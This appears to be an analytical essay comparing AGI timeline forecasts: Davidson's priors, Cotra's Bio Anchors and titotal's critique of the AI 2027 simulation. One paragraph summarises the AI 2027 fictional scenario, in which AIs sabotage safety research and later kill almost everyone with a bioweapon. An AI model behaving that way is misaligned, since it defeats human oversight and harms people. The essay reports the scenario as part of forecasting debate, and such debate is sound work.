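Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He trusts the class of scientific goals most, though his list of successes leaves out fields that failed, which he tried to correct for. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but seem to him the least relevant. Their history since then illustrates why a base rate is a good guide only while the process behind it stays the same. The yearly rate was based on the work of human mathematicians, but Williams notes that in 2026 AI produced proofs for two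 of the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

Davidson settled on 1 in 300, which now gives about 3% for the next ten years. Somebody who starts there needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach even odds on AGI by the end of 2036. With Laplace's rule, a ratio of 7 would do. Four independent observations, each two and a half times more probable if AGI is near, would together supply a ratio of 39, so extraordinary evidence needn't be a single spectacular result. (The observations do have to be independent, and news about AI seldom is.)

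The long history of failure lowers the estimate only slightly. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the chance of success within ten years was 3.2% at the beginning and is 2.6% after 70 years without AGI. Davidson concludes that past failure alone can't justify a very low probability. To arrive at a figure much under 5% by 2036, people must also believe that AGI always looked likely to take centuries or millennia.

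### How Davidson reached 8%

Davidson's published estimate was higher, at an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the start of 2021. Treating each calendar year as a trial gave only 4%. But a fast-growing field makes more attempts each year, so he also treated every 1% increase in total research effort as a trial. AI research had grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers in American science and industry as a whole, and this method raised the estimate to 8%. When he instead counted every 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate rose to about 15%, because cheaper chips and bigger budgets meant many more trials before 2036.

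He set the weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of these three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered the weight of each version according to how strongly it had implied that AGI would arrive before 2021. The average was 7.5%, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

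A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson answers that the size of a trial makes no difference if people start by judging the chance of success over a long period, such as 25% in the first century, and work backwards. The simple model also unrealistically treats AGI as most likely in the first year, so he built versions in which AGI requires several separate advances. After about 50 years of effort, the yearly chances in these versions were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

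Those versions assume that nobody knows how many advances are still missing. Sceptics who think they know can get far lower probabilities. If three unrelated breakthroughs were still missing in 2020, applying Laplace's rule to each from 1956 gives a 0.8% chance of having all three by 2036.

One comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Davidson's announcement, points out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had worried about this too, so he used the technologies under development in 2020 to set an upper limit, since a method that predicted many such breakthroughs every decade would be wrong somewhere. He denies that the prior would also make the coming of the Messiah likely, because no scientific field is working on that and people have waited for it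 much longer than 70 years.

The biggest limitation of Davidson's estimate is that it deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what AI researchers expect. Davidson imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI hadn't arrived. This person would give the same answer in December 2026 whether the best AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis or barely play chess. In 2021 Davidson thought that the omitted evidence should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but today it more plausibly raises that probability.

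### Who has to prove what

Williams begins his case for what he calls "responsible AI scepticism" with the prior that crazy things rarely happen. He describes a responsible sceptic as someone who accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, and who doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that progress is about to stall. He counts Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as responsible sceptics.

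They doubt that automated AI research, superintelligence and a transformed world will follow one another in quick succession. This whole sequence has a lower prior probability than AGI alone. If each step had a 50% chance given the steps before it (an invented figure), the sequence would have a 12.5% chance. But each step also has a slower version. AI might speed up AI research only gradually, or become superhuman at some things and stay mediocre at others, or spread through the economy over decades. Doubts about the fast sequence mostly shift probability to these slower versions, which is why Williams can doubt the speed and scale of the change and still think the direction is right.

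Conceding the direction commits a sceptic to little about dates, since somebody who expects AGI in 2090 also agrees with Kokotajlo about the direction. Williams's more practical concession is that sceptics without a decisive argument must allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) tries to shift the burden of proof. He argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument for any particular level, including one just short of human ability. He adds that Pinker has been doubting further improvement since 2019. Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines, and that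 any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others.

If Alexander is right, sceptics can't assume that progress will stop below the human level. But he hasn't given a reason to expect AGI by 2030, because an argument that GPT-9 will beat GPT-6 doesn't establish when GPT-9 will be released.

Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, whereas forecasters can give a probability. "No AGI by 2036" is also a claim about the future, and somebody who is 99.9% sure of it needs good reasons.

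### When a small chance is enough

Many people in effective altruism don't think they need to show that AGI soon is likely. Chappell argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautions. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes a similar argument in reply to a critic who cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought current approaches unlikely to lead to AGI. The commenter says that many people who call something unlikely would still give it a 10% chance, and that this is plenty to justify a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year.

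This is an argument from *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Another commenter objected that the money could have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. The first commenter replied that a proper calculation already includes those alternatives. It does, but the result depends on more than the chance of AGI this decade. If the risk of civilisation collapsing from other catastrophes is 1% or 2% a year, and a collapse would be nearly half as bad as extinction, effective altruists may already be spending too much on AI.

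A more serious objection is that some safety efforts could do harm. The objector cited proposals to race China to superintelligence, sabotage other countries' AI projects and bomb data centres. The two commenters disagreed about whether the people behind these ideas were recommending them or just predicting what states would do. Another commenter argued that even a pause passed by a democratic legislature after careful debate could be a mistake if the AI it stopped would have been harmless and useful to medicine. Safety efforts also conflict with one another. Donors have funded both an organisation that went on to build frontier AI and lobbyists who want to stop such AI. At least one of these funding decisions was almost certainly a mistake, and possibly both were.

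Caution can therefore count against acting as well as for it, and the probability somebody needs depends on what they propose to do. If an action gains *G* when AGI comes soon and loses *L* when it doesn't, it breaks even at a probability of *L* / (*G* + *L*). Here are three invented cases, in which only the ratio of gain to loss matters:

| Decision | Gain if AGI comes soon | Loss if it doesn't | Break-even probability |
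|---|---|---|---|
| Fund more safety research | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Pause the development of frontier AI | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Give up a five-year doctorate | 1 | 1 | 50% |

People who agree about the probability of AGI can still disagree about how much safety research would help. The commenter who thought superintelligence so improbable also argued that nobody can do useful research on the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. If that is right, safety research has almost no benefit and isn't worth funding, however probable AGI is.

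Assuming an enormous gain creates the opposite problem, because the break-even probability falls towards zero and any prophecy with enough at stake passes. Another of Chappell's commenters made this point with Hinduism, which has far more believers than imminent AGI does and also concerns matters of the highest importance. So anyone who argues from expected value still has to defend a probability. On the invented figures above, the 3% from Davidson's prior is enough to justify more safety research but far too low to justify a pause. Advocates of a pause have to argue from the evidence about AI itself that Davidson left out.

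## A forecast from computing power: the Bio Anchors report

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used some of the evidence he left out. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI model. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Her median estimate was 2050.

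The Bio Anchors report shaped how many AI safety researchers thought about timelines. Most forecasters now think its forecast of 2050 is too late, and even Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The report is a good test of how far careful reasoning can go wrong, because Cotra showed her working, stated her doubts and published a spreadsheet that anyone could alter.

### From a brain to a training run

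Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ of them per second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many, or 10¹⁶ per second.

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In the networks of 2020, the number of parameters grew roughly in proportion to the computation needed to run them, so Cotra estimated that her model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Bigger networks need more training examples, and based on the trend at the time, a network of that size would need about 10¹³.

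The hard part was deciding how long one example lasts. Cotra called this length the *effective horizon*: how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second is enough. For learning a new profession it might be years. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The training computation is then

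operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

For a medium horizon of about nine hours (32,000 seconds), this gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹³, or about 3 × 10³³. Cotra's median for this case is ten times higher, probably because she combined whole probability distributions, whose medians don't simply multiply.

Short, medium and long horizons gave her three of her six "anchors". The other three were:

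- **Genome.** This keeps a horizon of years but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.
- **Lifetime.** A brain running for a billion seconds, from birth to age 32, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because human products usually cost far more to make than nature's equivalents.
- **Evolution.** Cotra estimated all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm, for 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is 10⁴¹.

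She then assigned less probability to the smallest amounts of computing power. AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ operations in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if a little more than that were enough to transform the economy, some rich company would already have done it. This adjustment raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸ operations.

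Finally, she weighted each anchor by judgment, reserving 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. Anchors requiring less computing power than the medium horizon got 35% in total and the medium horizon got 30%, so the overall median falls near the medium horizon's own median, 3 × 10³⁴.

### From a training run to a date

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

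At AlphaStar's price, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. By 2025 it should have bought four times as many, so $1 billion would pay for 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the medium-horizon model needs 7.5 × 10³³ operations in 2025, about 19 million times as many as $1 billion would buy. Rising spending, cheaper computing and better algorithms together shrink that gap by a factor of 2.46 a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32). At that rate the gap closes in 18.6 years, and the training run becomes affordable around 2044.

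In Cotra's full model, the trends slow as they approach ceilings, including a limit on spending of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The probability of transformative AI reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. Epoch AI reads the model's probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

Algorithms have since improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Later measurements by Epoch AI suggest that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, while Cotra assumed a factor of about 1.3. The last column below changes only that rate. Both columns of dates use the simple arithmetic without ceilings, so the later dates are somewhat too early.

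| Anchor | Weight | Median operations, 2020 algorithms | Affordable at Cotra's rates | Affordable if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2027 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2053 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2060 | 2041 |
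| None of these | 10% | more | | |

For the medium horizon, correcting this one number brings the date forward by 12 years.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers work directly on improving benchmark results, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. If she had kept the 16 months, the simple calculation would have given 2039. Her cautious adjustment therefore accounts for about five of the 12 years, and her choice of study accounts for the rest.

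She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part than on any other main component.

The 2032 date also requires algorithms to become over 700,000 times more efficient between 2020 and 2032, whereas Cotra capped the total improvement at between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. At the faster rate, the medium-horizon date is 2036 with a cap of 100,000-fold and 2043 with a cap of 1,000-fold, which is hardly earlier than before. Measuring how fast algorithms improved over a few years doesn't establish how long they can keep improving at that rate.

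### Whether brains constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole method in a long fictional dialogue in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain reflects the design evolution happened to find, and that an AI could need vastly more or less, depending on what its builders know. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could have measured exactly how much energy a pigeon uses and still have had no idea when the first aeroplane would fly. He concluded that taking a weighted average of six such comparisons doesn't help, because none of them has much to do with the answer.

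Four years later, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) summed up his reply to Cotra: neither of them knew the date, her premises were clearly false, and if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

That is a good argument against any forecast that follows a single route to AI, since the fastest route determines the arrival date. Cotra partly agreed, and thought that for this reason her model gave too low a probability for the later decades. But the argument shows only the direction of a forecast's error, so someone who accepted all of it in 2021 would still have had no way to choose between 2028 and 2045.

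Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. He set out his own use of it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI through one gigantic run of trial and error, and that the model ignores factors almost certain to matter. He still thought it could show which probabilities were hard to defend:

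| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky's case is much stronger for the late dates than for the early one. If even the evolution anchor becomes affordable this century, a sceptic who gives transformative AI by 2100 a 5% chance has to explain what else will block it for so long. That reasoning limits how late transformative AI is likely to arrive but not how early, because a cheaper route might always exist, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He capped the probability for 2036 at 50% because many uncertain things would have to go right within 15 years, and because long horizons would require enormous training runs. The second reason depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had barely researched.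 At the faster rate, even the long-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2037, if progress doesn't hit a ceiling first.

### The 2026 reassessment

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) argues that Cotra got the hard parts right, in that AI improved mainly through bigger training runs, companies built giant data centres, and progress was smooth enough to measure. He attributes the forecast's late date mostly to underestimating algorithmic progress. By his figures, Cotra expected effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The long-run rates used above multiply to only about 2.5, so the miss may have been larger. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, the result was AGI in 2030.

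Alexander notes that 2030 matches what people now expect, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. By the corrected arithmetic, the largest run affordable in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy isn't growing at 20% a year, which counts against that anchor. The other five anchors haven't been tested yet, because the largest affordable run hasn't reached their medians.

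Alexander also thinks the choice of horizon made little difference, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the answer close to the medium horizon. But they cancel out only because Cotra's weights were nearly symmetrical around it. Using her own rates of progress, moving from the short horizon to the long one shifts the date by 18 years, which is more than correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress does.

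He considers the short horizon ruled out, since METR's tests show AI completing tasks that take people hours and AGI still hasn't arrived. But METR measures the length of the task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon concerns the length of the examples it learns from. She took seriously the idea that a model trained mostly on short examples would pick up skills that carry over to long tasks. Systems that learned largely by predicting the next word and can now work for hours are, if anything, evidence for that idea. (Companies also train them on longer tasks, so it isn't clean evidence.)

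A critic replying to Alexander on LessWrong rejects even this partial defence. The critic argues that multiplying rough guesses gives a decent estimate only when each is off by a small factor, and that averaging helps only if whatever produces the guesses has some connection to reality. An economist whose forecast gave 10% to the Second Coming and 10% to helpful aliens could not make it credible by pointing out that the two cancel. Cotra's evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by worms, which had no bearing on how humans evolved, and the critic takes this as a warning about all the other anchors.

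The objection about worms had little effect on the forecast date. A median depends on how much probability lies above it, not how far above it, so the evolution anchor could have been 10⁴¹ or 10⁶⁰ without changing the result. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the method, since Cotra admitted that she had spent the least time on this anchor and had left it high partly as a fudge.

Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's predicted change of method has happened. Since 2024, companies have improved AI by letting models use more computation to work through a problem before answering. The critic calls this exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Alexander thinks it is too small to count on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The critic concludes that Yudkowsky won and Cotra lost, which is fair on direction, but Yudkowsky never published a full forecast to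 compare with hers. In December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI, and that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here".

Two other critics identified the actual weakness before the outcome was clear. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and noted in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected in 2022 that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress and hardware prices as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. Cotra stated her doubts carefully in the text, but that didn't widen the model's distribution, which left a chance of less than 10% for dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

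### Did social pressure set the date?

Yudkowsky's explanation is less charitable. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* uses Bio Anchors as its main example of timelines that, in his view, Open Philanthropy reached by invalid reasoning and then used to guide its funding. He suspects that the organisation settled on views that would not lose it the respect of people it cared about. He counts only opinions from before late 2022, when ChatGPT made short timelines respectable. He also points to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to change its mind. By his account, all the money went to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

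Several facts don't fit this explanation well. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Davidson's successor model, whose median was 2043, existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021. One commenter with inside knowledge agreed that Open Philanthropy's median around 2020 was roughly 30 years away, but recalled that Bio Anchors was the only one of its reports to give that figure.

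Cotra's spending forecast is also hard to explain as a wish to look respectable. She predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy) predicted that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, its median forecast moved to about 2090. The superforecasters had no stake in Open Philanthropy's reputation, yet their forecasts were too low by even more than Cotra's, which suggests that nearly everyone underestimated AI in those years.

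Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters may have sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear longer timelines. That may be true, but agreement and disagreement with outsiders can't both be evidence of pressure.

The judgment calls inside the report would be better evidence. Pressure to reach a respectable date should push them consistently towards later dates. Two of Cotra's choices did move the date later: she lowered the probability that a small training run would be enough, and she assumed slower algorithmic progress. But her spending forecast moved it earlier, as did her assumption that a transformative model could do without many skills that evolution gave humans. Caution about an unusual claim would also produce later dates, even without any concern for reputation. Karnofsky admitted to such caution. On most topics "mildly surprised" would mean 60% to 65% to him, but here he said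 50% because he felt a burden of proof.

Dated drafts of the spreadsheet would be the best evidence of whether a wish to land on a respectable year influenced Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress. That influence is unlikely if she entered the rate before she saw what date it produced. If early versions gave 2035 and she then chose a slower rate without new evidence, Yudkowsky's account would be much more plausible.

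## A forecast from simulation: AI 2027 and its critics

Cotra reasoned from brains because in 2020 nobody could measure how close AI systems were to doing research by themselves. By early 2025 METR had a rough measure. It had estimated AI systems' *time horizons*, meaning the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a computer simulation that extended the trend in these estimates into the future, and the *AI 2027* team published it alongside the scenario in April 2025.

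The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2026, AI makes its software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and by March the company has an AI that can do all its coding. AIs then improve one another until, within about a year, they far surpass people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other it slows down and humanity survives.

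It would be natural to assume that the simulation produced the story's dates, but it didn't. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The timelines forecast came late and mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Still, the modelling did change the authors' minds. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, and the AI Futures Project's record of his forecasts gives Lifland and Jurkovic's argument as the main reason. (He added that he probably found it convincing because events had already shaped his intuitions.)

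Lifland also explained why the story contains so many dramatic events. A shock with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any given month, but slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. A story made only of the most likely version of each month would therefore contain too few dramatic events.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The simulation forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do all the coding involved in AI research. An AI company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human research engineer it employs, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI doesn't have to be good at deciding which research to do.

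The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and assumes that horizons are doubling every 4.5 months. METR's figures implied a doubling time of about 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, so 4.5 months was a compromise.

Lifland and Jurkovic then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's middle estimate was about 250 hours, or a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, it takes 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's estimate and 16 to reach Lifland's.

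Lifland put more trust in the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which METR has scored both AI systems and human experts. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5, about what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. The best AI at the time scored roughly 0.6. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and guessed how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own guesses.

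| Gap (median months at 2024's pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Juggling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in an AI company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
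| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Some of these guesses were based on very little evidence. For the work without tests or clear instructions, Lifland multiplied three ranges he had estimated by intuition. He had an AI model, o3-mini, do the calculation, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly right to him, so he used it. If the three ranges are independent and lognormal, the answer should have been about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4 instead of 6. The two-month difference between the medians hardly matters when the range is so wide, and the width itself shows how little anybody knew.

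FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the method, but its forecasters' median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. The method therefore allowed forecasts to differ by about five years. FutureSearch also warned that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

Both methods then add a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The forecasters assumed that in early 2025, AI assistance was already making algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast as they would without it. By the time a superhuman coder arrived, this multiplier would be 8.5 in Lifland's estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which this loop doesn't affect, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall AI progress 4.75 times as fast.

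The simulation draws random values for most of these inputs from their ranges, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His own median was 2030, because he thought the factors the models left out would probably cause delay.

### A curve that reaches infinity

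Lifland gave a 45% chance that horizons would keep doubling at a steady rate, 45% that the doublings would get faster, and 10% that they would get slower. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up gave this rule in words, and Titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, turned it into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

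Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T*₀ and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the last. Then *n* doublings take

*t* = *T*₀[1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + … + (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹] = *T*₀[1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] / *a*.

Solving for *n* and doubling the starting horizon *H*₀ that many times gives the horizon at time *t*:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀(1 − *at*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon shoots up to infinity as *at*/*T*₀ approaches 1. Here is the curve with the model's central values (*H*₀ = 15 minutes, *T*₀ = 4.5 months, *a* = 0.1), before any speed-up from AI-assisted research:

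| Time since start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 3.75 years | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the values in the two columns are so close that it would be hard to tell them apart using noisy data, but two years later one is more than 150 times the other.

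The forecast depends heavily on *a*. Reaching Lifland's threshold of ten work-years takes 73 months if the doubling time stays constant, 51 months if each doubling is 5% faster than the last, 37 at 10%, and 28 at 15%. Yet the original model fixed *a* at 10%, so its simulated range of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. Hobbhahn had made the same complaint about Cotra's model.

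Titotal pointed out that the date of infinity, *T*₀/*a*, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily horizons double depends on how capable AI already is. This is a good answer. Under this correction, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

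Titotal persuaded the authors to drop one of their arguments for why doublings should get faster, which was about companies releasing models sooner after training them. If that trend had any effect, it would make doublings slower. The authors now rely mainly on two other arguments. The first is that very long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does. The second is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures horizons by how long people take. Steady doubling can never reach infinity, so growth has to speed up at some point.

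The argument from infinite horizons is sound if an AI with an infinite horizon will ever exist, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. Growth could stay close to a steady exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, as the authors concede. Lifland later estimated how much easier longer tasks get, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last as horizons grow from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. By his own intuition, then, assuming that each doubling is 10% easier throughout made the curve too steep at the start and not steep enough later. He called this weak evidence, though substantial compared with the other evidence available.

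### Mistakes in the model and its presentation

Titotal ran the simulation's speed-up formula backwards to check it against the past, and found it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The formula also gave a multiplier below 1 for dates far enough in the past, which would mean that AI assistance had once slowed researchers down.

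The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would have made the full multiplier 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder. The code instead applied exponential growth to the full multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, and got 3.06. Fixing this alone made the first method's median date nine months later.

With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve fits METR's historical data well, although the forecasters attribute this largely to luck. They also admit that they didn't run the model backwards before publishing, and that doing so would have exposed the bug. This was a serious omission, since the test needed no new data.

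The problem with the RE-Bench part of the second method was instead the assumed ceiling on scores. AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to past scores and found that AI would reach 1.5 during 2026, but this required assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal let the fitting procedure choose the ceiling, it came out just above the current score, so AI would never reach 1.5. The forecasters reply that a ceiling of 0.5 is absurd when METR's reference solutions score 1.0. They are right, but the data couldn't locate the ceiling, so the date depended on their judgement.

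More importantly, the simulation never used the fitted curve. Lifland and Jurkovic entered their own ranges for when AI would reach a score of 1.5, and Lifland's extended to 2031. Titotal at first accused them of leaving this input out of the write-up and called that a falsehood. The input was in a table, and titotal corrected the post and apologised, but maintained that the write-up gave readers the impression that the model used the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic have since clarified the text. They basically agree that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and blame time pressure.

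Titotal also examined a graph in the scenario that showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve towards March 2027. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the figure in the model was 10%. The graph left out METR's two oldest data points and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. The authors later found a bug in the code for the curve.

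The graph mattered because people compared new results with it. When OpenAI released new models that April, Alexander wrote that their horizons landed "on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo was more careful, saying that the data seemed consistent with the prediction but that it was far too early to call. The AI 2027 team points out that the model's typical path was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so against that path the new results would have looked like even stronger evidence for short timelines. That may be so, but the published curve was an illustration, so comparing new results with it did not test the model.

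Titotal's deepest objection would apply even to a model with no bugs. METR's data had 11 points, and the simulation had at least nine adjustable parameters. Titotal fitted two curves to those points, each with three parameters, and could see almost no difference in how well they fitted. One was the authors' formula, which reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other accelerated more gently and reached a few months. Titotal then drew six curves that somebody could defend, without endorsing any of them:

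| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

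The authors liked this part and said it would have fit on their own blog. But titotal concludes from it that 11 data points can't support such an elaborate model. The authors answer that if they left out a factor such as AI-assisted research, they would have to adjust for it afterwards by intuition, and nobody could inspect the adjustment.

### Whether a flawed model beats none

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors, but they didn't accept that the model was bad. In a first reply, Lifland called it the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged critics to do better. The fuller response argues that the only alternative to modelling is intuition, and that using both is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, even if only that it is too remote to matter.

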